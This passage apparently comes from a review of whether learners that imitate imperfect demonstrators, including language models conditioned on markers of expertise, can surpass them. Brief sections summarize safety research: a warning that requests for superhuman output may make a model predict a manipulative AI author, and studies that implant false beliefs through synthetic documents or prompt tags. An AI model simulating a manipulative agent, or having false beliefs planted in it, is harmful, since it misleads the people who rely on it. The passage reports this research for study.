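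| All three are experts, and the best policy uses the edge two thirds of the time | $\tfrac23\times\tfrac23\times\tfrac13 \approx 0.15$ |
| The handle is best, and the other two operators act at random | $1\times\tfrac14\times\tfrac14 \approx 0.06$ |

The explanation that fits best is that the edge is the correct grip. The learned policy then never takes the handle, and the only competent operator is given an expertise near zero. A plain imitator would take the handle a third of the time. With seven or more possible grips, the second explanation fits best, and ILEED would only match plain imitation. ILEED could still learn to take the handle if each operator had a single expertise value for all tasks and the two who grip the edge were erratic on the other tasks.

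Mistakes that demonstrators share are more of a danger than mistakes that are merely consistent. *REALM* (Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues, 2026) applied ILEED's blend to language models that learn from human labels, with answer options in place of actions. In one simulation, one annotator was right 90% of the time and two were right only 10% of the time. On three tests with four or five options, the method improved the largest model's accuracy over ordinary training by an average of 7.4 points when wrong answers were random, and by 6.9 points when each annotator made their own fixed kind of mistake. But these fixed mistakes all differed, so no two annotators ever chose the same wrong answer.

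The method works even with one label per question, when Dawid-Skene has no agreement between annotators to use. It also did well on real labels. On Wikipedia comments that annotators had marked as personal attacks or not, it reached 92.4% accuracy, against 84.7% for ordinary training. The researchers had deliberately combined the 150 most accurate annotators with the 150 least accurate. The method gained almost nothing on another task, where trained raters were of similar quality. It also did not clearly beat the best annotators of the Wikipedia comments, some of whom matched the reference labels on every comment they saw.

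### Models that allow for bias

Beliaev and Pedarsani (2024), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, give each person a personal bias as well as noise. Their method, IRLEED, infers what people are trying to achieve from what they do. It assumes that person $i$ pursues a distorted goal $r+\epsilon_i$, where $r$ is the true reward and $\epsilon_i$ is that person's bias, and chooses actions with probability

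$$\pi_i(a|s) \;\propto\; \exp\big(\beta_i\, Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)\big).$$

Here $Q_{r+\epsilon_i}(s,a)$ is the action's long-run value under the distorted goal, and $\beta_i$ now measures the person's precision, so a person who is precise but biased reliably chooses the wrong action.

They compared the two methods on a simulated spacecraft landing, using only recorded demonstrations. A score of 1 matches the best of three simulated demonstrators.

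| Demonstrators | ILEED | IRLEED |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1.06 | 1.18 |
| Biased | 0.85 | 1.14 |
| Noisy and biased | 0.84 | 1.34 |

ILEED beat the best demonstrator only when its assumption of pure noise was true. Bias doesn't always make it fail, since on an easier task, balancing a pole on a cart, it scored 1.05 with biased demonstrators and 1.38 with noisy and biased ones. IRLEED's better results depend on the demonstrators having different biases. The researchers generated each bias separately, and the method treats whatever the demonstrators have in common as the true goal, so a bias they all shared would become part of that goal. Beliaev and Pedarsani also prove only that the true reward is one of the best fits, not that it is the only one.

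*Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies demonstrators who share the same bad policy. Its six simulated demonstrators mix, in different proportions, actions from a fully trained program and a half-trained one. In the harder test, 5% to 15% of each demonstrator's actions are good, so a vote would choose the bad policy. ILEED did about as well as plain imitation. On a simulated four-legged walker, ILEED scored 1,377 and plain imitation 1,473, both close to the half-trained program's 1,266.

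Pan and colleagues' own method uses the differences between demonstrators in their proportion of good actions. It trains a network to predict which demonstrator produced each action. If 15% of one demonstrator's actions are good and 5% of another's are, a good action is three times as likely to come from the first, while a bad action is slightly more likely to come from the second. The predictions therefore separate the actions into two groups, but don't show which group is good. ILEED avoids this problem by assuming that bad actions are random. Pan and colleagues instead ask an expert to check a few actions, and find that one is usually enough.

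The resulting policy scored 5,932 on the walker, while the best demonstrator's recordings average about 2,100. The recordings and the expert's answers were not enough to reach that score. On the recordings alone, only 52% of the actions that the method marked as good were good. This rose to 98% after the system practiced in the simulator and used its own attempts to refine the scores. Separating good actions from bad also depends on the demonstrators making the shared error at different rates. If all six made it equally often, knowing who took an action would not help determine whether it was good.

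## Conditioning on markers of expertise

Estimating a demonstrator's reliability requires a record of who did what. Most of the text that language models learn from has no such usable record, but much of it carries signs of skill, such as a player's rating, a web address, a vote count or a formal style. A developer can include these markers of expertise in the training data, and a user can then ask the model for output that matches the marker of highest skill.

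During training, the developer puts a marker of expertise before each example, so the model learns what usually follows each marker. The user later supplies the most favorable marker, and the model continues from it. *On the Effectiveness of Offline RL for Dialogue Response Generation* (2023) describes a version for chatbots. The developer scores every reply in the data, sorts the scores into bins, gives each bin its own token, and trains the model to predict a reply from the conversation and the token. At test time, the model always gets the token for the top bin. This resembles training on the top bin alone, except that the model also learns how weaker replies differ from good ones.

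### The ceiling inside the group

Conditioning changes which demonstrators the model imitates, but not how it imitates them. Let $g(i|x,m)$ be demonstrator $i$'s share of the training text that deals with question $x$ and carries marker $m$. Given the marker, a perfect imitator reproduces

$$\hat f(y|x,m) \;=\; \sum_i g(i|x,m)\, f_i(y|x),$$

which is the average of the people who write with that marker. (This assumes that people answer the same way with the marker as without it.) If their shares are the same on every question, the original proof applies again within the group:

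$$R(\hat f_m) \;=\; \sum_i g(i|m)\,R(f_i) \;\le\; \max_{i:\,g(i|m)>0} R(f_i).$$

Suppose a database contains many players rated 1000, who find the best move 30% of the time, and three players rated 1500, who find it 60%, 50% and 40% of the time. If the three contribute equally, a model conditioned on a 1500 rating finds the best move 50% of the time. That is much better than the database as a whole but worse than the best player. Conditioning on a narrower marker, such as the best player's name, would raise the model to 60%, which only matches that player.

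Selecting a group is not enough to beat its best member, but the user has three ways to try. First, sampling at a low temperature can approximate a majority vote of the group. A select group may make less varied errors, though, and Zhang and colleagues give this as the reason their strongest ChessFormer gained nothing. Second, the user can combine specialists by changing the marker to suit the question. In the two-doctor example, requesting a cardiology journal for heart questions and a dermatology journal for skin questions could filter out the wrong specialist entirely. The imitator's score would then rise from 86% to 90%, while each doctor still averages 70%. Third, the user can request a better marker value than any in the data and hope that the model extends the trend.

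### How much a marker reveals

Most markers identify experts imperfectly. Suppose 10% of writers are experts, and 90% of experts use a formal style, as do 30% of non-experts. Among 1,000 writers, 90 experts and 270 non-experts write formally, so only 25% of the formal writers are experts. If everyone writes the same amount, a model asked for formal writing will mostly reproduce the views of non-experts.

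Bayes' rule separates the marker's contribution from the number of experts there were to begin with:

$$\frac{P(\text{expert}\,|\,m)}{P(\text{non-expert}\,|\,m)} \;=\; \frac{P(\text{expert})}{P(\text{non-expert})}\times\frac{P(m\,|\,\text{expert})}{P(m\,|\,\text{non-expert})}.$$

The last fraction is the marker's strength. For formal style it is 3, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 1:3. The next table compares several markers, assuming that experts are right 90% of the time and others 50%.

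| Marker | Experts who have it | Others who have it | Strength | Share of experts in the group | Plain imitator's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 1 | 10% | 54% |
| Formal style | 90% | 30% | 3 | 25% | 60% |
| Technical vocabulary | 90% | 10% | 9 | 50% | 70% |
| Article in a specialist journal | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 96% | 88% |

The journal is the strongest marker because almost no non-experts publish there, even though most experts in the example don't either. Markers weaken when non-experts adopt them. If 90% of non-experts also wrote formally, formal style would not help identify experts. The strengths of markers multiply only when the markers are independent both among experts and among non-experts, so a second sign of formality adds little to the first.

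A marker's strength also determines whether a vote can overcome a shared misconception. In the earlier example of one lawyer and nine laypeople, requesting formal writing raises the correct answer's share of the text from 10% to 25%, so at a low temperature the model still gives the myth. The correct answer becomes the more common one only if the marker's strength is above 9.

### Upvotes and citations

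A vote count measures what readers approve of. Suppose 40% of the posts on some question are correct and 60% repeat a myth that 70% of readers believe. Twenty-one readers each vote for the posts they agree with, and a post counts as popular if most of them vote for it. A post that repeats the myth becomes popular 97.4% of the time, and a correct post 2.6%. Fewer than 2% of popular posts are correct, so a user who requests popular posts does far worse than one who doesn't specify popularity.

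If 70% of the readers knew the right answer instead, the same request would raise the share of correct posts from 40% to 96%. Conditioning on popularity works like a vote among the readers, and reproduces any error that most of them share. Citations work the same way, with researchers as the voters. Researchers probably know more about the subject than most readers of a forum, but they can also share a mistake.

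### Web addresses in pretraining

The largest tests of markers add web addresses to language models' training text. They measure whether the model learns faster from the same text, and whether a user can steer the finished model toward better answers by choosing an address. Faster learning does not raise the ceiling, because the proof already assumes a perfect learner.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's domain name in front of it for the first 90% of training. They left the names out for the last 10% so that the model would also work without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% on ten tests. Ordinary training reached 55.7% with the same number of tokens and needed 240 billion to reach 56.7%. The test questions came without domain names, so this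 result is about learning speed.

Replacing each domain name with a random string gave the same speed-up. The benefit therefore came from labels that group documents by source, and did not depend on what the names meant. Gao and colleagues suggest that the model may learn to prioritize useful sources, or may just organize the material better without distinguishing sources by quality.

To test steering, they put the name of a site in front of the questions. The sites included 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts, and Fact Monster, a trivia site.

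| Site named before the question | ARC-Easy (science) | ARC-Challenge (science) | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 43.2% | 54.7% | 48.4% |
| 4chan | 66.7% | 41.1% | 53.6% | 47.8% |
| Fact Monster | 70.7% | 45.7% | 60.9% | 52.4% |

The trivia site beat the forum on every test, although with 1,000 questions per test a difference of a point or two could be chance. It is less clear that the model was following more reliable authors, because trivia sites consist largely of questions followed by correct answers, and the name may have helped by making the format familiar. The benefit also shrank when the prompt included five worked examples, with an invented address suited to each test raising the ten-test average by only 0.5 points. A model trained without addresses gained 0.1 points from the same prompts, which suggests that a marker is not much use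 unless it was present in training.

*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, 2025) compared URLs with other markers, including a classifier's score for each document's educational value, using 1.5-billion-parameter models. A model trained with full URLs needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained without markers on 100 billion. Educational scores and topic labels did not speed up training. The benefit of URLs appeared only when the prompt contained worked examples. The study also failed to reproduce the gain from Gao and colleagues' training schedule, perhaps because its data and test software differed from theirs.

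Their steering results come closest to requesting the best value. When they asked the model trained on quality scores for the top score, its average rose from 46.6% to 47.0%, barely above the 46.7% of a model trained with no markers. A suitable address raised the average of the other model trained with markers from 47.8% to 48.3%.

Later that year, *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi et al., 2025) found that quality scores do help if they are precise enough. The dataset had already dropped documents that scored below 3 out of 5, so rounded scores sorted the rest into only three groups. Two-digit scores sped up learning about as much as addresses did. Using both markers together gave a faster start but no lasting gain. These results again concern learning speed, and the scores rate how educational a page is, not whether it is true.

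### Protecting useful knowledge from junk

An experiment with invented biographies shows more clearly how a source marker can help learning. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how many bits of knowledge a model stored per parameter. One eighth of the training text described a limited set of people, and each of their facts appeared 100 times during training. The other seven eighths described people drawn from a pool of 100 million, so most appeared at most once.

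The junk reduced the model's capacity for the useful facts by a factor of about 20. When the researchers put a special token in front of every useful biography, the reduction fell to a factor of 2. With 300 exposures to each useful fact, the junk reduced capacity by a factor of 3 without the token and had no effect with it. Nothing in training identified the token as a sign of quality, so the model had to learn that text with the token was worth storing.

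The useful biographies were worth storing because they were repeated. The junk biographies were no less accurate, but each appeared too rarely to learn. When the junk instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm, even without a token. The experiment shows that a marker can direct a model's limited memory toward facts that recur. It does not test whether a marker helps the model prefer true statements to false ones, and false statements such as popular myths can also recur.

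### Markers of how well things turned out

A rating or an address describes a source. A marker can also describe the outcome of a particular action, such as whether the player went on to win. In that case the model can beat even a lone demonstrator. Suppose a player finds the best move 40% of the time, and goes on to win 60% of the time after the best move and 30% of the time after any other. Among moves from games that the player won, the best move's share is

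$$\frac{0.4\times0.6}{0.4\times0.6+0.6\times0.3} \;=\; 57\%.$$

A model that imitates only the games the player won therefore finds the best move more often than the player does. This method uses a score for how well each action worked, which strict imitation does not have. But it is the setting where researchers best understand what happens when a user requests the highest score.

They call the total reward from an attempt its return. In general, if the demonstrator takes action $a$ in situation $s$ with probability $\beta(a|s)$, a perfect learner asked for return $G$ takes it with probability

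$$\pi(a|s,G) \;=\; \beta(a|s)\,\frac{P(G\,|\,s,a)}{P(G\,|\,s)}.$$

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, prove how far such a learner can fall short of the request. Let $H$ be the number of steps, each worth at most one point, and $\alpha$ the smallest chance, over the possible starting situations, that a recorded attempt reaches the requested return. Let $\epsilon$ be the largest chance that a step has an unexpected result. If the system lowers its target by the points it has already earned, its average return falls short of the request by at most

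$$\epsilon\left(\frac{1}{\alpha}+2\right)H^2.$$

If nothing depends on chance after the start, $\epsilon$ is zero and the learner achieves exactly the requested return, provided that some recordings achieved it. With 10 steps, $\epsilon=0.001$ and $\alpha=0.1$, the shortfall is at most 1.2 points out of a possible 10. If only one attempt in a thousand reaches the requested return, the bound exceeds 100 points, so it guarantees nothing. The bound also doesn't cover returns that never occur in the data.

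When rewards depend on chance, the formula can't separate good decisions from lucky ones. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0.9, while another gives 1 with probability 10% and otherwise nothing. Only the second action ever gives 1, so a learner asked for 1 always chooses it and averages 0.1. Asking for 0.9 would fix this, but a better request doesn't always exist. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, a good action gives 1 with probability 90% and a bad one gives 1 with probability 10%, but the demonstrator takes the bad action 90% of the time. Each action accounts for half of the successful attempts, so the learner takes each half the time and averages 0.5. This is better than the demonstrator's 0.18 but well below the 0.9 it would average by always taking the good action.

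The return for a whole attempt also doesn't show which parts of it were good. *Free from Bellman Completeness* (2023) gives an example with two steps, each of which offers one action worth a point and another worth nothing. In the recordings, one attempt scores only on the first step and another only on the second. Combining the good action from each would score two points. No recorded attempt does this, so in the paper's analysis the learner imitates the attempts worth one point and picks the wrong first action half the time. For the same reason, a learner conditioned on the result of a whole chess game may fail to combine one player's openings with another's endgames.

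Brandfonbrener and colleagues found the same problems in simulations. In one test, a point had to reach a goal, and the recordings came from a random walk that tended to drift past it. When a ring of penalties surrounded the goal, almost no recording had a positive return, and learners that were asked for a high return never achieved one. The learners did well when the reward rose gradually toward the goal. On most standard robotics datasets, they did worse than methods that estimate the value of each step separately. They performed well on a pen-handling task, where the human demonstrations were already good. The researchers conclude that requesting a high return is much like copying the top few percent of the recordings, and that the best recordings limit both methods.

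### Requests beyond the observed range

A user can request more than any demonstrator achieved. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this an extrapolation request and notes that the training objective does not constrain how the policy responds.

Setting a target return higher than any in the training data sometimes produces a score above the best demonstration. *Decision Transformer* (2021), which popularized conditioning on a target return, reports that this happened on some Atari games, including Seaquest. But *Adjusting the Output of Decision Transformer with Action Gradient* (2025) describes a small test in which the researchers left the best actions out of the training data. The model had difficulty extrapolating to them, while versions that also used a separate estimate of each action's value could choose actions absent from the data.

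One could train a chess model on games by players rated up to 1000, with each game tagged with the players' ratings, and then condition it on a rating of 2000. The model might extend trends in the data. For example, if players lose their queen less often as their ratings rise, it might predict that a 2000-rated player rarely does. But it has no trend to extend when players at every observed level make the same mistake. Maia, for instance, predicts the tempting mistake b6 up to a rating of about 1500, so games by players rated under 1000 would give little evidence that a 2000-rated player would avoid it.

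In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) directly changed a network's estimate of player skill. Two networks learned to predict the text of 16 million Lichess games without seeing any ratings, but their internal activity still reflected how well the players played. Karvonen averaged this activity separately over 2,000 games by strong players and 2,000 by weak ones. Adding the difference between the averages to a network's activity during play raised its estimate of skill, and subtracting the difference lowered it. The table gives the results of 5,000 games in each condition against Stockfish at its lowest setting, counting a draw as half a win.

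| Network and starting position | Unchanged | Skill raised | Skill lowered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger network, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| Smaller network, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| Larger network, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| Smaller network, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

The large gains came in games that opened with random moves, which look like beginners' play. A classifier using the network's internal activity labeled 99.4% of these games as low-skill, so the network was probably predicting the weak moves that usually follow such an opening. Raising the network's estimate of the players' skill restored some of its existing ability.

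From a normal start, the larger network's gain is only about 20 rating points. Karvonen puts this version of Stockfish at about 1300, which would place the network near 1440 before the change and 1470 after it, below the training games' average of 1690. Zhang and colleagues' figure of 1550 for the weakest Stockfish would place the network roughly level with that average. On either estimate, the network stayed well below the strongest players in its data, so the experiment is not a case of extrapolation.

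A method that Fan and colleagues call context-guided generation goes further by exaggerating the effect of a marker. It compares the model's probabilities with and without the marker, then amplifies the difference:

$$P_\gamma(y|x) \;\propto\; P(y|x)\left(\frac{P(y|x,m)}{P(y|x)}\right)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma=1$ this is ordinary conditioning. Larger values favor whatever is more typical of marked text than of text in general. In principle, this can correct a mistake that most experts make, as long as they make it less often than other people. Suppose 10% of all writers and 20% of experts answer a question correctly, and the rest repeat one myth. A vote among the experts would always pick the myth, while ordinary conditioning gives the right answer 20% of the time. That rises to 27% with $\gamma=1.5$, the value Fan and colleagues mostly used, and to 74% with $\gamma=4$.

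The method exaggerates every difference between experts and other writers, including jargon and fashionable mistakes. Fan and colleagues did not test whether it makes answers more accurate than the sources. Their usual tests were unsuitable because they rely on undistorted probabilities, and their models were too small to answer questions freely, so they had GPT-4o rate how well the models continued passages about health and history.

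### When the likeliest author is not human

Hubinger and colleagues warn in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a request for superhuman work makes the model predict an AI author. This also follows from how markers work. Their example is a request for an exceptionally strong chess game. In 1990, brilliant people had most likely played such a game, but by 2022 a computer almost certainly had.

Suppose AI systems write 1% of all documents, and a certain level of quality appears in one human document in a million and one AI document in a hundred. Learning that a document has that quality raises the probability that an AI wrote it from 1% to 99%. The shift grows as the requested quality moves further beyond what people can do, and as AI systems improve and write more of the available text.

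Hubinger and colleagues add that predicting a manipulative AI could be dangerous even if the model is not very capable, and that its training data need not contain any such AI. A user could instead specify a human author, for example by asking for work from the present day, but this would again limit the model to what a human could produce.

If the training data include games by chess engines, a model asked for exceptional chess may outplay every human in the data just by imitating the engines. This would not count as exceeding its best demonstrator, because the best demonstrator is an engine.

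### Telling a model that it is an expert

Many users try a simpler form of conditioning by beginning their prompts with "you are an expert". In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) studied such prompts on six language models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, accuracy was 71.6% without an expert description, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. Accuracy fell in all four subject areas.

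On open-ended tasks, which another language model graded out of ten, long expert descriptions raised scores by 0.65 for extracting information and 0.60 for science and engineering, but lowered them by 0.65 for programming, 0.20 for humanities and 0.10 for mathematics. In one example, a model correctly worked out the probability of rolling at least 3 with two dice, then got it wrong when told that it was a mathematician. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone, and suggest that the description shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

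Studies disagree on whether giving a model an expert role helps. Hu and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which expert roles improved reasoning, a 2024 study that found no reliable benefit across 162 roles, and a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues in which role-playing made reasoning worse. Hu and colleagues' own tests of models trained on another model's written reasoning may explain some of the gains. These models did better on reasoning, programming and science with any description, and the matching expert helped no more than an unrelated one, so the extra text seems to have mattered more than the expertise.

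These are weak tests of whether conditioning on expertise can work, because developers had trained all six models to follow instructions as well as to imitate text. Still, there is reason to expect little from telling a model that it is an expert. Articles by experts rarely begin with such a statement, so it is probably a poor sign that expert writing follows. A source's name is a better sign. Gao and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Weller and colleagues in which adding phrases like "according to Wikipedia" to the prompt improved models' performance.

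## What a language model learns about reliability from text alone

In the conditioning experiments, a developer supplied the marker or a user chose it. Most training text doesn't indicate which sources deserve more weight, but a model could still learn to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones. It might learn more from reliable sources during training, which would improve its answers whatever the prompt. Or it might only learn to recognize what kind of author it is imitating, which would make it better at imitating both reliable and unreliable authors.

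### Why prediction rewards tracking reliability

Tracking reliability helps a next-word learner if errors cluster, so that a page with one false statement is likely to contain others. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, work out the benefit in a simple case. Each training example makes two statements about unrelated subjects. With probability $\rho$ both statements are correct, and otherwise both are random. Suppose a learner has memorized the correct answers. If it also uses the first statement to judge whether the second will be correct, its average training penalty on the second falls by

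$$H(\rho) \;=\; -\rho\log_2\rho-(1-\rho)\log_2(1-\rho)$$

bits, as long as there are many possible answers. The saving is a full bit when half the examples are correct, but only 0.08 bits when 99% are.

Small networks trained on such data first memorized the facts, then more slowly developed an internal signal that separated correct statements from incorrect ones. In the researchers' mathematical model, the signal comes from comparing the stated answer with the memorized one. A match makes the network more confident in its memory for the next statement.

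The network stores whichever answer was most common in training, which is also how Ravfogel and colleagues define truth in their model. If most of the training text repeated a myth, the same mechanism would treat the myth as a sign of a reliable page and its correction as a sign of an unreliable one.

The evidence that errors cluster in real text is weak. Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had labeled each event as real or not real. Two events from the same article were both labeled not real about twice as often as expected by chance. But an event can be labeled not real because the article correctly reports that it didn't happen, such as a canceled strike, so the labels don't measure how often authors are wrong.

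### Random tags that became signs of reliability

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would absorb more from a source that had been reliable before. They used Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced the people's names with random aliases and wrote definitions such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where qwerty is a tag that stands for the source and xyz is the alias. Separate training examples contained questions and answers about the aliases, such as what xyz did (queen).

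Definitions with one tag always matched the answers, while those with another tag never did. A definition with the second tag might say that an alias referred to Socrates when the answers described someone else. Both tags were random strings, so the model could learn what they meant only from this pattern.

In a second stage, the researchers trained the model on definitions of new aliases, 320 for each tag, without any questions. Nothing in this stage rewarded the model for treating the tags differently. Yet the model later answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions had carried the reliable tag. The researchers describe the differences in learning as small but significant.

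In Pythia models, the effect became noticeable at one billion parameters and was stronger in larger models. This may be partly due to larger models knowing more, since a model can't notice that a definition is wrong unless it knows something about Socrates. But outside knowledge isn't essential, because a much smaller network trained from scratch on a number puzzle also showed the effect, though weakly.

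One result does not fit the idea that the model had learned how reliable each source was. The second stage also included definitions with a third tag that the model had never seen. When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did better on definitions with the unfamiliar tag than on those with the reliable one. A learner with sensible estimates would rank an unknown source between a reliable one and an unreliable one. The researchers could not explain this result. When they combined the two stages into one, the model did better on definitions with the reliable tag than on those with the unfamiliar one.

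The model could also rely too much on a source's record. In another test, each tag behaved as described for only 95% of its definitions, so the reliable tag introduced some definitions that contradicted the training questions, and the unreliable tag introduced some that agreed with them. The model absorbed the wrong definitions with the reliable tag more than the correct ones with the unreliable tag, even though it had seen five answered questions about each alias.

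Krasheninnikov and colleagues' leading explanation concerns how training on one text affects predictions about another. Let $L_d$ be the training penalty on a definition and $L_q$ the penalty on a matching question. A small training step of size $\eta$ on the definition changes the penalty on the question by about

$$\Delta L_q \;\approx\; -\eta\,\nabla L_d\cdot\nabla L_q,$$

where each gradient $\nabla L$ is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to raise that penalty fastest. If the two gradients point the same way, learning the definition also teaches the answer. The researchers measured these gradients for the new aliases before the second stage, and found that they were better aligned for the reliable tag. It is still unclear why the first stage has this effect.

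A further test suggests that the model did not look up the source when it answered. A simple classifier given the model's internal activity on a question could not identify which tag had introduced the alias, although it could when the definitions put the alias before the tag. If ordinary text works like the standard version, where the tag comes first, a model could learn claims from a source without recording where they came from. It could not then discount them if the source turned out to be unreliable.

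The experiment used artificial data, in which a definition was reliable only in the sense that it helped predict other text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that widespread conspiracy theories or common misunderstandings could make a bad source look reliable in the same way.

### A preference for formal writing

Models also acquire preferences of this kind from ordinary training. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) wrote biographies of 1,000 fictional people, giving each person two conflicting sets of facts. One set appeared in five texts written in one style, and the other in five texts written in a different style. After training Llama 2 7B on the biographies, they checked which version of each fact the model assigned a higher probability to. If the model had no preference between the styles, each style's version would have the higher probability 50% of the time.

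| Styles in conflict | How often the first style's facts won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |

The preference for newspapers over novels was just as strong when the test statements read like a novel, so the model was not simply matching the style of the test. Larger Pythia models showed a stronger preference for newspapers over social media.

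Li and colleagues propose that a language model learns to give more weight to text that looks like a newspaper because newspapers tend to agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers that contradicted each other about some fictional people, and added more biographies that supported one group more often than the other. For other people, with one biography from each group, the model favored the group that had more support. When the added biographies supported both groups equally, the model had almost no preference.

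This works roughly like the Dawid-Skene model, since sources gain influence by agreeing with others, and it has the same weakness when many sources share an error. The preference is also modest. The language model picks a newspaper's claim over a contradicting social media post about three times in five, so two or three posts repeating the same claim might well outweigh the newspaper.

### A truthful type of author

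A model could learn what reliable sources have in common instead of tracking each source separately. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, call this the persona hypothesis. Encyclopedias, health agencies and good newspapers cover different subjects, but they share a formal style and many beliefs. If a model represents them as one type of author, it can apply what it has learned about that type to subjects that only some of them cover in its training data.

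Joshi and colleagues first tested whether a model identifies the type of author before it answers. They gave Alpaca, a model trained to follow instructions, questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. They then used a simple classifier to predict, from the model's activity on the question alone, whether its answer would be truthful. The classifier reached an F1 score of about 65%, better than chance but far from reliable. Because it had no access to the answer, they think it probably picked up the style of the question or a false assumption in it. For example, "Why do bulls hate red?" suggests an author who believes the myth.

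In their second test, the researchers trained Alpaca on some of the questions and tested it on 164 others about unrelated facts. Another language model judged most of the answers, and the researchers checked them by hand.

| Training | Truthful on TruthfulQA (model judge) | Truthful on TruthfulQA (human judges) | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions (human judges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.0% | 31.7% | 54.2% |
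| Truthful answers | 74.4% | 58.0% | 59.4% |
| Untruthful answers | 9.8% | 6.7% | 30.7% |
| General trivia (TriviaQA) | 24.4% | 15.2% | 45.3% |

The model could not have learned the answers to the test questions from the answers to the training questions, and training on a fifth of the data worked as well as training on four fifths. Both findings suggest that training mostly changed which of its existing answers the model gave.

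But the model may have just learned to answer "no" more often, which Joshi and colleagues note is often correct on TruthfulQA because many of its questions contain a false assumption. On the separate set, truthful training raised the score by only 5 points, well within the margin of error of about 11 points. Untruthful training lowered it by 23 points, so the evidence that a model can generalize a tendency to repeat misconceptions is stronger than the evidence that it can generalize a tendency to avoid them.

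### Truthful or merely similar

In their third experiment, Joshi and colleagues simulated authors and controlled which ones agreed with each other. These simulated authors wrote equations using made-up operators, each with two possible meanings. For example, an operator might mean either addition or subtraction, so applying it to 3 and 2 would give 5 or 1. The researchers picked one meaning of each operator at random to count as true. They trained a small network on the equations, each labeled with its author.

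Three authors used all four operators, and four others used only three. The researchers then tested how the network would complete equations in which these four used the missing operator. In one version of the data, two of the three fully observed authors were truthful about nearly everything and the third about almost nothing. The network predicted that an author among the four who had been truthful so far would also be truthful with the missing operator, and that an untruthful one would not. In the other version, each of the three fully observed authors was truthful about a different pair of operators. The network no longer generalized consistently, and it predicted that the most truthful of the four would be wrong, because the most similar fully observed author was wrong about the missing operator.

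The effect therefore depends on truthful authors forming a cluster. The network works like a service that recommends films by finding viewers with similar tastes. It did not need to identify the true meaning, and could not have done so, because the researchers chose that meaning at random. Authors who share the same mistakes would form an equally useful cluster.

This makes it hard to say what a truthful persona in a real model represents. Joshi and colleagues define truthful text as text consistent with facts that most domain experts accept, so their tests cannot distinguish truth from expert opinion. They also acknowledge that the features behind the cluster may be spurious. If the main feature is formal style, the model would be more likely to treat a well-written falsehood as true. If it is agreement among experts, the model could do better than most people on questions where experts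 are right, but it would repeat the experts' mistakes.

Simple classifiers applied to the network's internal activity just before it answered could recover the true result at least 92% of the time and the false one at least 79% of the time, whichever kind of author the network was imitating. When imitating an unreliable author, the network may therefore have computed the right answer without using it.

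### Training on text labeled false

A model that tracked reliability well should not adopt claims from a document clearly marked as false. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 AI-written documents for each of several false claims, and varied how credible the documents appeared. The model adopted the claims to the same extent whether the documents attributed them to famous real institutions, invented ones or nobody in particular. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is uncertain.

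The researchers also put a notice at the top of every document saying that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. A longer version identified the false parts. Both notices reduced the model's acceptance of blatant falsehoods, such as a claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. They had little or no effect on plausible ones, such as a claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. When asked directly whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily identified them as false.

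A perfect imitator would have learned what such documents contain and left its other answers unchanged, because it could use the notice to predict exactly when the false claim would appear. The real model's other answers changed too. The only method that fully prevented this was training on conversations instead of documents, with an instruction to pretend that the false claim was true. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model then learned the claim as part of a role.

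The models in these studies and in the tag experiment had different evidence about reliability, which may explain why the results seem to conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model was trained on text in which a tag's definitions repeatedly failed to match other text. Slocum and colleagues' model was trained on thousands of documents that agreed with one another, and the only sign that they were false was a statement saying so. Training may teach a model to discount a source whose claims have failed to predict other text without teaching it to discount documents that are merely labeled false.

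Training can also teach a model to rely on a marker. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, trained a model on documents that each followed a tag containing a false fact and treated that fact as true. They then put new false facts in the tag and asked simple questions. The original model answered as if such a fact were its own knowledge 9% of the time, compared with 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. This is only loosely comparable to learning from sources, because the fact is in the prompt when the model answers. But it suggests that a model needs many varied examples before it treats a marker as a general sign of what to accept.

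### Knowing that a source is poor and acting on it

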